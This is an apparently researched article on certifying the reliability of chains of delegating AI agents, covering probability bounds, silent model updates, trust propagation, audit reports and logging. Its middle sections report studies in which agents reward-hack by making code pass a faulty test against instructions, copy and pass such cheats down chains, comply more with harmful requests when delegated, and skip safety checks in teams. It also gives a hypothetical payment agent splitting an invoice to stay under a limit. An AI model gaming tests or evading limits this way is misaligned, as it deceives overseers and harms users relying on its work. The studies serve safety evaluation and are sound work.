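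If the user knows only that each of the three agents succeeds 60% of the time, the floor on how often all three succeed is zero. Knowing that each pair succeeds together 38% of the time raises the floor to 16%. In the example of the 100 invoices, all three succeeded exactly 16% of the time, so a user who wants a higher floor needs more data.

In records of four agents on 717 tasks, all four succeeded on 53.3% of tasks. The success rates for single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of 24.55% on this figure, and adding the rates for the four groups of three raised the bound to 41.16%. Most of the remaining gap comes from sampling uncertainty. Without it, the rates for groups of three would have put the figure between 52.7% and 53.4%.

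All four agents had run on the same tasks in this case, so counting complete successes would have been easier and would have supported a better floor of about 0.50. The linear program is more useful when nobody has run or recorded the whole chain together. The table of results looks the same either way, so the researchers' software uses the direct count only if somebody explicitly states that the whole chain ran.

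The same reasoning suits a chain in which each party can compare records only with its neighbours. For three parties,

$$P(E_A \cap E_B \cap E_C) \ \ge\ P(E_A \cap E_B) + P(E_B \cap E_C) - P(E_B).$$

Suppose A, B and C each succeed 98% of the time, and each neighbouring pair succeeds together 97.5% of the time. All three then succeed together at least 97% of the time, whereas the separate rates alone guarantee only 94%. A and C don't have to exchange anything, but the records must cover the same mix of tasks, and B's operator would probably have to pass the figures on.

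The program doubles in size with each added agent, so fifty agents would have about $10^{15}$ joint outcomes. A long chain would therefore need separate certificates for shorter stretches, and combining those would lower the floor again.

### Why a fitted model can get worse with more data

A statistician might instead choose a formula for how the agents' results depend on each other, fit it to the records and calculate the chain's success rate. A common choice, the one-factor Gaussian copula, treats the results as depending partly on one hidden factor, such as task difficulty.

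Different patterns of failure can produce the same success rates for single agents and pairs. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example in which three agents each succeed 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. The fitted formula puts the chance that all three succeed at 39.2%, but another pattern with the same single and pair rates puts it at 33.0%. If the second pattern is the true one, no amount of data on single agents and pairs will reveal the mistake.

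More data makes the certificate less likely to be correct. The analyst reports a lower bound somewhat below 39.2% to allow for sampling error. With few tasks, the allowance is large, so the bound may fall below the true 33.0%. As the number of tasks $n$ grows, the allowance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ while the formula's 6.2-point error stays the same, so the reported bound eventually becomes almost certain to exceed the true value.

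In simulations of this example, a bound that should have been valid 95% of the time was valid in 36% of runs with 250 tasks, 7% with 500 and 1% with 2,000. When the formula was correct, the bound was valid in 94% to 96% of runs at every sample size. The floor from the linear program was valid in every run, whether or not the formula was correct.

The simulations show that this failure can occur even when the confidence interval is narrow, but not how often real agents would cause it, because the example is deliberately the worst pattern that fits the records. The researchers use the fitted figure only as a diagnostic and never certify it.

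### When a model changes without notice

If a firm monitors a chain every day using an ordinary confidence interval and certifies it as soon as the figures look good, false certificates become much more likely, because a bad chain will eventually have a run of good results by chance.

Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a test that the firm can stop at any time. Suppose the firm wants evidence that the chain succeeds more than 80% of the time. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies the score by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. If each task's chance of success is at most 80%, whatever the earlier results, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The firm can therefore issue a certificate once the score reaches 20, which takes 26 tasks if all of them succeed.

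This certificate is permanent once issued. In a check of their software, the researchers followed a successful run with 340 consecutive failures, and the certificate remained in place. This is mathematically correct, because the test concerns whether the chain was ever better than 80%, but a user who wants to pay an invoice today needs to know whether the chain is that reliable now.

These certificates no longer apply once the model is upgraded, and the firm may not hear about the upgrade. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 model services from 10 providers over more than four months. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, and two providers they contacted would not share details. An unchanged version number does not rule out a change either. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that a provider can change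 a model's configuration while keeping its name, and the provider may not consider the result a new model. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that compliance documents may then describe a different system from the one customers are using.

Suppose each of five hops is 98% reliable, and an update lowers one of them to 90%. The floor for the chain falls from 90% to 82%, and the ceiling falls from 98% to 90%. The old certificate still shows 90% as the floor, though that is now the ceiling.

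An update can also make a chain less reliable without changing any party's own error rate. Suppose two checkers from different organisations each miss 10% of bad orders, and their misses are unrelated. One organisation then moves its checker to the model the other uses. Both checkers still miss 10%, so each organisation can honestly renew its certificate. But if the correlation between their misses rises to 0.9, the share of bad orders that get past both goes from 1% to 9.1%.

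Customers can test for some changes themselves. *CertClaim* (2026) presents a way to check whether a coding service runs the model it claims to. The method worked reliably in all 18 settings tested, while every earlier method was unreliable in at least a third of them. However, it failed to detect a blend of a model and its predecessor that changed the agent's behaviour less than permitted changes do. Such a test also requires access to the service, which the user at the top of a chain may not have.

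### Three layers for a single agent

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, take a different approach. Instead of bounding the chain from separate rates, they arrange a system so that people can measure the conditional factors in the chain rule directly. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. Its plan passes through three layers:

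- The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's request and the home's rules before the robot does anything.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are ones in which the robot may act, such as whether a room is closed for a medical procedure.
- The functional layer controls the robot's movements and stops it before a collision.

Each layer guarantees what the next layer assumes. The researchers argue that no single check could replace the three, because the information they need becomes available at different times. Nobody can know from the plan alone that a room will be closed or that a resident will step into the corridor.

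With illustrative success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the floor is 0.77 and the product is 0.787. But if the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the other layers may do better on the plans that remain. Assuming conditional rates of 0.94 and 0.96, the chain rule gives

$$0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 \approx 0.857.$$

The gain depends entirely on those two conditional rates, which the researchers chose for illustration. They acknowledge that measuring such rates is an open problem, because each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps and the layers may share a model. All the rates need measuring again after a model update.

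One of their proposed lower bounds is also wrong. It starts from the floor and adds the rate at which each pair of layers fails together. A task on which all three layers fail is then subtracted three times and added back three times, so it isn't counted as a failure. In their example, this bound is 0.830, which is higher than the 0.826 that the exact formula gives with the same inputs. The simple floor of 0.77 is unaffected.

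Bensalem and colleagues treat correlated failures as a problem of excessive caution. This is reasonable when all the layers must succeed, but it would not be if one layer existed to catch another's mistakes.

The comparison with Bhardwaj and colleagues depends on what somebody can measure. In a care home, one operator runs all three layers and can record how each performs on plans the previous one approved. In the invoice chain, the payment company would have to report how C performs on B's correct orders, rather than on its own tests or on orders from all its clients. It seems reasonable for a firm to ask for this in a contract, since it needs only records that B and C could compare between themselves.

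The three-layer design covers a single agent, and Bensalem and colleagues leave its extension to chains of agents open. They suggest that the extension would need another layer to trace each instruction back to a verified person. It would also have to deal with agents that mislead one another without any single message looking malicious. A success rate measured on an agent working alone may be the wrong figure to put into any of these formulas, because the agent may behave differently when working with other agents.

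## Agents that behave differently among other agents

Suppose the payment company tests C by itself on a thousand orders, and C pays 98% of them correctly. The floor, the product and the chain rule all use C's success rate inside the chain. Using 98% for that rate assumes that C will do equally well when other agents send it work, share its records or draw on its budget.

In this case C's own rate changes, whereas in correlated failure, such as when B and C run on the same model, each may keep its certified rate while their mistakes fall on the same invoices. The floor allows for any amount of correlation, but it holds only if the rates used to calculate it are correct. If C's rate drops from 98% to 80% among other agents, the true floor for the chain can fall by the same 18 points, and the certificates won't show the drop.

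*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves, for a formal model of agents that exchange messages, that a system can be unsafe even if each of its agents is safe in isolation. The chaining rule is consistent with this result because its contracts cover every run, including the runs in which neighbours send messages, which a test of C alone doesn't cover.

### Copying a cheat that passed

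Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. An agent therefore cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test.

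Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code that teammates submitted in the previous round. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those teams produced their own cheats, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as which problems they had. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record:

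| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

The 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because of one sentence stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In another experiment, where agents saw no one else's work, 30 of the 68 that read this sentence cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 that did not read it. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

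Catching cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that any visible cheat also shows them how to do it.

Suppose C can read a log in which another payment agent split a 12,000-euro invoice into three payments to stay under the limit, and the bank accepted all three. C might then split the next large invoice too, although it never did so in a thousand separate tests.

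Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether an agent copies cheating depends on the task as well as its neighbours.

The agents in these teams and networks worked side by side on the same problem. In a delegation chain, B and C have different jobs, and C may never see how B does its own. In one experiment that was closer to a handoff, an agent saw a cheat that had been accepted, then wrote notes for a fresh agent, which had to solve a new problem. The fresh agents cheated 39% of the time, only slightly more than the 32% when the first agent had seen an empty record. When the first agent went on to the new problem, it cheated 70% of the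 time. Written notes seem to carry much less of the effect than a shared history does.

### Cheating that passes from hop to hop

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested chains of agents in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small models until they cheated on coding tests, then let an ordinary agent use passing programs from one of these models as examples. Each later agent saw only the passing programs of the agent before it.

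Suppose a small share $x_t$ of the programs passed on at hop $t$ are cheats, and the next agent reads $k$ of them. It sees a cheat with probability of about $k x_t$ and then copies it successfully with probability $\theta$. If an agent that sees no cheats produces a passing program with probability $u$, then

$$x_{t+1} \approx \frac{k\,\theta}{u}\, x_t.$$

With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the multiplier is 0.625 if agents solve 80% of tasks and 1.25 if they solve 40%. Even if agents are equally willing to cheat, cheating can therefore die out on easy tasks and spread on hard ones, where there are fewer honest programs to dilute it. The experiments fit this pattern. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheat had left, and it became more common in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents.

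In a version closer to ordinary delegation, one of the cheating models wrote a plan and an ordinary agent had one attempt to carry it out. The second agent cheated on 0.2% to 16% of problems, depending on the model, but never cheated when the planner was honest.

A model's name is a poor predictor of how readily it copies cheating. When Hu and colleagues showed agents examples from one of their cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in 52% to 85% of its programs, and GPT-5.5 did so in under 1%. In Vaid's experiments, however, the OpenAI models copied cheats and the Claude model did not. The two studies used different model versions, but also different kinds of cheat and different instructions.

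The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also provides evidence from outside the laboratory. It describes OpenAI agents that used exploits other agents had suggested on a message board. The effect of the suggestions is uncertain, because an agent would probably have found the board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat.

### The same model as delegator and delegate

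*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 harmful requests, given first directly to a single agent and then to a delegator that could pass the work to a delegate running on the same model. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully complied with 30.6% of the requests when alone, but its delegate fully carried out 77.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 20.4% to 4.1%, mainly because the delegator refused more often.

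Some of DeepSeek's increase came from the delegator's instructions, which pressured the delegate to finish the job. Without that pressure the rate was 46.9%, still well above 30.6%. GPT-5's increase, from 22.5% to 36.7%, is harder to interpret because its delegator usually removed the harmful part of a request before passing it on, and the measure counts every instruction the delegate carried out in full.

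The experiment is closer to a delegation chain than a team is, but it concerns requests that an agent should refuse, so it doesn't show whether C would pay an ordinary invoice less accurately because the order came from B.

### When each agent leaves the checking to another

Agents can also become less safe around other agents without copying anything. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine on the same software project. The team's manager split the project into eight parts and gave each to a coder.

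One project was a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. The other project was a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation.

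The table gives the number of percentage points by which the team's safety score fell below the single agent's. All five models are Anthropic's.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one project and the smallest on the other. A test of a team on one task is therefore weak evidence of how the team will behave on another.

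The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own part and nobody checks the whole. To test this, they had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tried the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had attempted a fix. They compared single agents with teams twice, first controlling only for the agents' model and then also for these three behaviours.

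On the sepsis project, single agents scored 24.1 points higher in the first comparison but 3.9 points higher in the second, so the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. On the recommender, the gap fell from 12.4 points to 10.4, which was not a statistically significant change, so something else explains most of that gap.

The 84% is also weaker evidence than the gap. The researchers assigned runs at random to teams or single agents, so the arrangement caused the gap. But they only observed the testing and fixing, so some other feature of a run might have led the agents both to test more and to write a safer program.

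Several obvious remedies did not reliably help:

- agents reviewing each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system
- a group chat
- telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety
- requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager

Naming a safety lead worked better. The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished system and let it change any file. This raised the sepsis score by 26.4 points over the ordinary team, and the three behaviours accounted for 76% of the gain. A safety specification, which the manager wrote before splitting up the work, added 15.2 points. The specification hardly changed how much the agents tested, so it probably made each coder more cautious within its own part. Using both the lead and the specification added 31.8 points on the sepsis project, but recovered only 8.5 of the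 12.4 points on the recommender.

The team is effectively one hop with eight branches, all under one operator. The user's firm could appoint a safety lead over A and B, but the payment company would probably not let that lead rewrite C. A specification can pass between the companies more easily, provided it stays intact through the handoffs.

### One agent for each user

The agents in those teams all had the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people and share a resource. Across 77 scenarios, it compared one agent acting for all the users with a team in which each user had a separate agent.

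In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they could not. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

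A single agent has an advantage unrelated to its conduct because it receives every user's request. But missing information does not explain every failure. In a second setting, agents had to book urgent patients into a full clinic. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the responsible Opus 5 agent had all the facts in 57% of the cases where it missed the deadline.

Personal assistants also often placed group orders before reading relevant messages. Someone had almost always sent the relevant request to the assistant placing the order, but it had reached that assistant's context in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders with a software check that blocked the order until the assistant had read its messages, this fixed 73.1% of them, compared with 45.5% for a plain rerun.

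These experiments are more relevant to places where delegation chains meet than to single chains, because no agent in them hands a task down a chain. Chains meet when, for example, two payment agents draw on B's budget or one payment company serves many firms. Each agent there might keep its promises to its own user while the group as a whole does badly, so certifying each agent separately would not reveal the problem.

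### Putting the company into the certificate

A certificate could deal with this by including tests of the agent alongside the other agents it will work with. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend testing the assembled system in the configuration it will run in. They acknowledge this is difficult, because agents and the links between them change, agents adapt to one another, and the same starting point can lead to different results.

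The number of possible chains also makes testing difficult. If any of ten agents could fill each of four positions, there would be 10,000 chains. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) also reports large swings in outcomes after changing only the sequence in which agents with fixed roles took part. A firm could test a chain it uses every day, but a payment company cannot test C with every agent that might send it an order.

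Tests that cover only part of a chain are difficult to combine. Calculating the floor from joint records requires assuming that B has the same success rate with every neighbour. But B may behave differently when tested with A than when tested with C, so the combined figure may not describe any real chain. The records need to come from the whole chain working together, even if each party sees only its own part of them.

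The alternative is to state the behavior of the surrounding agents as an assumption. C's certificate might read "98% of orders paid correctly, provided that no agent whose work C can see has broken the payment rules". This is honest but not very useful, since neither the user nor the payment company can see all those agents, so the condition would remain a residual assumption.

An assumption about what C receives would be easier to satisfy. The certificate could require that C receives only the fixed fields of an order and cannot read other agents' logs, messages or past work. The payment company can enforce this with ordinary software, regardless of which other agents are in the chain, and can test C under the same restriction.

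Isolation would also block warnings, which held cheating to 12% after three rounds in Vaid's networks, compared with 30% without them. Its effect on performance depends on the job. In the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, teams that could not exchange messages did very badly on the computing budget and group order tasks. In the clinic task, where agents shared a calendar and patient notes, Opus 5 teams handled 81.0% of cases successfully without messages and 69.5% with them. Isolation therefore probably suits C, which needs only an account, an amount and an approval, better than B, which has to work out what the user wants.

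## Relying on an agent's word for the agents below it

The payment company can restrict what C receives, but the user's firm cannot see whether it does, or which other agents C hires. The firm has to rely on B's reports, and B has to rely on C's.

This is partly by design. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents cooperate without seeing inside each other, and IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents this as a benefit because it protects private data and intellectual property. Two companies could still agree to disclose more, but A2A does little to support this. Tomašev and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had no standard place to attach a chain of signatures. They add that a delegator would accept, without further checks, a task marked as completed.

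### Reliance passes down the chain, but trust does not

In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) object to any account of trust in which B can add to the things A trusts without A's consent or even knowledge. Suppose the firm stopped dealing with a bank after a fraud, and C sends its transfers through that bank. If trust were transitive, the firm would now trust a bank it had ruled out.

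Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, separates trust from reliance. Reliance is transitive. If A relies on B and B relies on C, then A relies on C, whether A knows it or not. A needs trust when it has to accept a risk because it can't find out for itself. In one of Christianson's examples, Bob issues a security certificate for Alice's software after Carol has run the tests. Alice relies on Carol but doesn't have to trust her, because the tests are public and Alice can repeat them if she has the skill.

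For Christianson, A trusts B about a statement if A would believe the statement on hearing it from B. There is then a tempting proof that trust is transitive:

- C tells A that the supplier has been paid.
- If B knew what A knows, B would know that C had said this.
- B trusts C about payments, so B would believe it.
- A trusts B's competence, so A should believe whatever B would believe if B knew the facts.

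This proof never uses B's honesty, so it would also work if B were a habitual liar. The second step is wrong because A knows what C said to A, but not what B would have understood by it.

In the counterexample, Carol holds a backup copy of Bob's secret key, and her machine is about to lose power while Bob is offline. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string. Bob knows that this message means Carol has destroyed the key. If Alice had adopted Bob's trust in Carol, she would falsely believe that the string is Bob's key, although Bob has told her nothing and Carol has done exactly what Bob wanted.

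### Good work and good judgement

In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang (2007) distinguishes trusting someone to do a job well (functional trust) from trusting them to recommend others who do it well (referral trust). A chain of trust needs functional trust in its last link and referral trust in all the earlier ones. The earlier links must also cover the job in the last link. If A trusts B to recommend agents that make euro payments, that trust doesn't extend to recommending agents that exchange currencies.

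B's certificate for writing correct orders is therefore the wrong kind of evidence about C. A needs to know how often B judges payment agents correctly, and B could do this poorly even if it is excellent at writing orders.

A recommendation can mislead even when it is honest and the recommender's own trust is justified. In Christianson's example, Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always serviced his car well. But Carol gives Bob special treatment because she would like to go out with him, and Alice gets worse service. Similarly, a payment company might run extra checks for its largest customers, and a recommendation from one of them would then mislead a small firm.

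### What a chain of opinions is worth

Jøsang's subjective logic is a method for calculating with opinions of this kind. An opinion consists of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1, and a base rate $a$, the probability one would assume without any evidence. After $r$ good experiences and $s$ bad ones, the opinion is

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

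For example, 18 good experiences and no bad ones give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1.

Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, give a rule for discounting an opinion that arrives second-hand. Suppose A's opinion of B as a judge is $(b_1, d_1, u_1)$, and B reports the opinion $(b_2, d_2, u_2)$ about C. A's opinion of C should then be

$$b = b_1 b_2, \qquad d = b_1 d_2, \qquad u = d_1 + u_1 + b_1 u_2.$$

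A adopts B's opinion of C, good or bad, only to the extent that A believes in B's judgement. The rest of A's opinion of C is uncertainty. A's disbelief in B also counts as uncertainty, because a poor judge of C gives A no information about C.

The invoice chain has three such links between A and the bank's transfer tool T. Suppose A's opinion of B's judgement, B's opinion of C's judgement and C's opinion of T's work are all $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$:

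| Opinion of T's work | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's, from experience | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 |
| B's, based on C's report | 0.810 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| A's, based on B's report | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.190 |

Between C and A, belief falls by 0.171 and disbelief also falls slightly, so uncertainty rises. If each link were instead based on 18 good experiences and no bad ones, A would end up with a belief of 0.729, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.271.

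Three independent agents that each succeed 90% of the time also have a combined success rate of 0.729, which means they fail on 27.1% of tasks. The 0.729 in the table does not imply that failure rate. If B is a poor judge, the bank may still be paying perfectly well, but A has less reason to think so. To get a probability, A calculates $b + au$, where $a$ is the base rate. If 95% of bank transfers go through correctly anyway, A's estimate for T is about 91%. In a very long chain, belief and disbelief both shrink towards zero, so the estimate approaches the base rate and the chain gives A almost no information.

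The rule assumes that a bad judge is ignorant rather than deceitful. Jøsang and colleagues offer another rule for a judge who consistently reports the opposite of the truth, under which two disbeliefs combine into belief, but they doubt that it makes sense beyond two links. An agent that reports everything as good fits the first rule better, provided A has noticed that it does this.

The rule also ignores the base rate for B's honesty. Jøsang and colleagues describe a stranger who asks someone about a garage in a town known for its honest citizens. The stranger has no experience of that person, so the rule gives the advice no weight. A version that uses the base rate fixes this, but it can produce a belief of 0.99 with no evidence about the person. Jøsang and colleagues suggest using this version only for the last link and concede that there may be no single rule that suits every situation.

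The opinions must also be independent. In another of their examples, one person with a belief of 0.7 tells six others, who also pass the opinion on among themselves. The last person should end up with a belief of 0.49, but treating every route as a separate source gives 0.76, which is higher than the original belief. An agent could easily make this mistake when several others recommend C after reading the same agent card. Jøsang therefore prefers that B pass on C's opinion unaltered instead of blending it into B's own, which would also help A notice a shared source.

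### A report from each agent on the one below

Tomašev and colleagues propose that B send A a signed summary of C's work with its next scheduled update. In their example, the summary records that a subtask is complete, has a quality score of 0.87, and used five GPU-hours. A then has to judge only how well B checks C's work, which a trusted third party could certify.

When the job is done, B also hands over the signed statements it has collected from the agents below it. A first checks B's own work, then inspects a statement that C signed to check that B verified C's work. The second check seems weak, since C's signature proves that C made a claim but not that B tested it.

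B's signature likewise proves that B issued the summary and that nobody has altered it. This is useful if there is a dispute later, but the value of the summary depends on what B did before signing. Suppose C gets 100 of 1,000 payments wrong, and B never flags a correct one:

| What B does | Errors B reports | Payments B reports as correct | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the bank statement and finds 80% of errors | 80 | 920 | 20 (2.2%) |
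| Does the same, but hides half of what it finds | 40 | 960 | 60 (6.3%) |
| Only reads C's "completed" messages | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |

A good report looks the same to A in all three cases. Worse, the B that checks nothing reports the fewest problems, so if A chose its delegates by their reports, it would choose that one.

B has a motive to hide errors if it chose C and gets paid once A accepts the work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a delegate put up a deposit, which it can lose if the delegator successfully challenges the work within a set period. An error discovered later would still lower the delegate's reputation score. Both measures work only if someone discovers the error. An unpaid supplier will complain, but C could leak a confidential contract without anyone finding out.

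An honest B may also be unable to check the work. Agents often delegate a job because they lack the skill or access to do it, so they may also be unable to judge the result. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the delegator keep splitting a task until somebody can verify each piece. They also propose a new A2A field where the delegator states what evidence it requires, such as a signed test log. A delegate that cannot supply it would have to decline the task. This should work well for payments and computer code. For open-ended research, they accept that the delegator needs either a delegate it already trusts highly or expensive human oversight.

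A can avoid some of this by asking for evidence it can check itself. If the bank signs a receipt and B passes it up unchanged, A can verify the bank's signature without trusting B about the contents. A then relies on B as Alice relied on Carol's tests. When the details are secret, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the data. C could prove that the account it paid is on the approved list without disclosing the account. The proof covers only the computation, so it would not show that the money arrived.

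### How auditors deal with subcontractors

Companies have long bought services from suppliers whose own suppliers they never see. A payroll or payment company hires an independent auditor to examine its controls (its procedures for preventing and catching errors) and gives customers the auditor's report instead of letting each of them inspect the company.

Two kinds of report are common. ISAE 3402 reports, which follow a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, cover controls that affect customers' financial reporting. SOC 2 reports, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants developed, can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Either kind can be type 1, which covers the design of the controls on a given date, or type 2, which also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

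If the company uses a subcontractor, the audit can handle it in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also examines the subcontractor's relevant controls. Under the carve-out method, the report describes what the subcontractor does but excludes its controls. A SOC 2 report then lists the controls that the company assumes the subcontractor has. The auditor still examines how the company monitors the subcontractor, for example whether anyone at the company reads the subcontractor's own audit report. This is close to what Tomašev and colleagues want from A, except that an outsider does the examining.

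Suppose the payment company runs C on a cloud host's servers, and the host rents space from a data-centre operator. The firm wants to know that no outsider can tamper with C. If each company carves out the next, the reports look like this:

| Report on | Controls the auditor tested | Assumption about the next company |
|---|---|---|
| Payment company | Only authorised staff can change C. Staff review the host's report every year. | The host keeps its other customers out of C's servers. |
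| Cloud host | Customers cannot reach each other's servers. Staff review the operator's report every year. | The operator lets only authorised people near the machines. |
| Data-centre operator | Guards check every visitor against a list. | None |

The firm needs all three reports, and it must match each assumption to a control that the next auditor tested. This is the chaining rule carried out by hand, and any unmatched assumption remains a residual assumption. The reports must also cover the same period. If the payment company's report runs from January to December and the host's report ends in September, the firm has no evidence about the host for October through December.

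The inclusive method would give the firm a single report, but both the host and the operator would have to let the payment company's auditor examine their controls. If only the host agreed, the report could include the host and carve out the operator.

These reports can also list controls that the customer must have, such as cancelling the logins of staff who leave. C's assumption that every order under the firm's login comes from B belongs on such a list. In the invoice example nobody had taken responsibility for making sure this was true, and the firm would at least have learned from the list that it was responsible.

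### When the delegates change from task to task

The carve-out list would be easy to adopt. In its report on each task, B could state which work it delegated and what it assumes about the delegates. B could leave out their names to protect its commercial relationships, but then A could not look up their certificates.

An auditor's independence is harder to reproduce among agents. Audits have a conflict of interest too, because a company pays its own auditor, but professional rules bar auditors from reviewing their own work or holding a stake in the client. B could not meet a standard like that, because it chose C and depends on C's output to finish its own job, though the third party that certifies B's monitoring might.

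The inclusive method depends on knowing the subcontractors in advance. A company usually keeps the same cloud host for years, whereas C might find a new delegate and use it only once. An auditor who examined C's delegates last year would have learned little about this new one.

An auditor could instead examine how C chooses its delegates. Suppose C's rule is to hire only agents with a current certificate for the task, and to refuse the task if it finds none. The auditor can test this rule on past handoffs even if each one went to a different delegate. If C followed the rule in all 300 randomly sampled handoffs, the auditor can be 95% confident that C breaks it less than 1% of the time, as long as C and its mix of tasks stay the same. In Jøsang's terms, this is evidence for referral trust in C. The delegates' own certificates would still have to provide the evidence that they do good work.

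The rule could also require C's delegates to follow it when they delegate, which would extend it to agents that C never deals with directly. Each of those agents would need its own audit. If four agents in a row each break the rule on up to 1% of tasks, up to 4% of tasks could involve an uncertified agent.

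## Reconstructing a chain that no party saw whole

Anyone looking for the tasks that involved an uncertified agent needs a record of which agents took part, and so does a user whose task went wrong. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without a record that links all three agents, the user cannot tell which one went wrong or whom to ask for a refund.

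The records should let a complete outsider rebuild the chain. For the handoff from B to C in the invoice example, the outsider would need at least these entries:

| What the outsider needs to know | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which task the work belongs to | An identifier that stays the same from the user's request to the bank |
| Who handed work to whom | B to C |
| What B asked for | Payment of 4,000 euros to one supplier for invoice 44 |
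| Under which permission | Payments of up to 4,900 euros to that supplier, until tonight |
| What input B had | A's request and the supplier's invoice |
| What came of it | T's answer to C, "completed" |

### Accurate logs that do not fit together

Most companies already keep logs, and it's tempting to think that an investigator could simply collect them. Suppose B orders C to pay two invoices from the same supplier, each for 4,000 euros. A manager then stops one of them. C's calls to the bank do not include an invoice number, so the three logs look like this:

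| Log | Entries |
|---|---|
| B's | 10:00, orders C to pay invoices 44 and 45. 10:02, tells C that a manager has withdrawn approval for invoice 45. |
| C's | 10:01, asks T to transfer 4,000 euros, no answer. 10:03, asks T to transfer 4,000 euros, completed. |
| T's | 10:03, pays 4,000 euros. |

Perhaps C tried to pay invoice 44, got no answer, tried again, and correctly dropped invoice 45. Or perhaps C never retried invoice 44, and the payment at 10:03 was for invoice 45, which the manager had already stopped. The logs are accurate and identical in both cases, but C had permission for the payment in only the first.

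Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that this problem is general. Write $E$ for the recorded events with all their details, $L$ for the links that show which event triggered which, and $R$ for the assignment of each event to the delegation that authorised it. If the logs do not record $R$, what an investigator sees is a function $F$ that ignores it:

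$$F(E, L, R) = F(E, L, R') = (E, L)$$

for any two assignments $R$ and $R'$. With at least two events and two delegations, there is always more than one possible assignment, so the logs cannot settle which is right. The conclusion is almost built into the premise, but it does mean that cleverer analysis of the same logs is no general remedy. An investigator might still guess correctly from amounts and times, as long as tasks rarely overlap.

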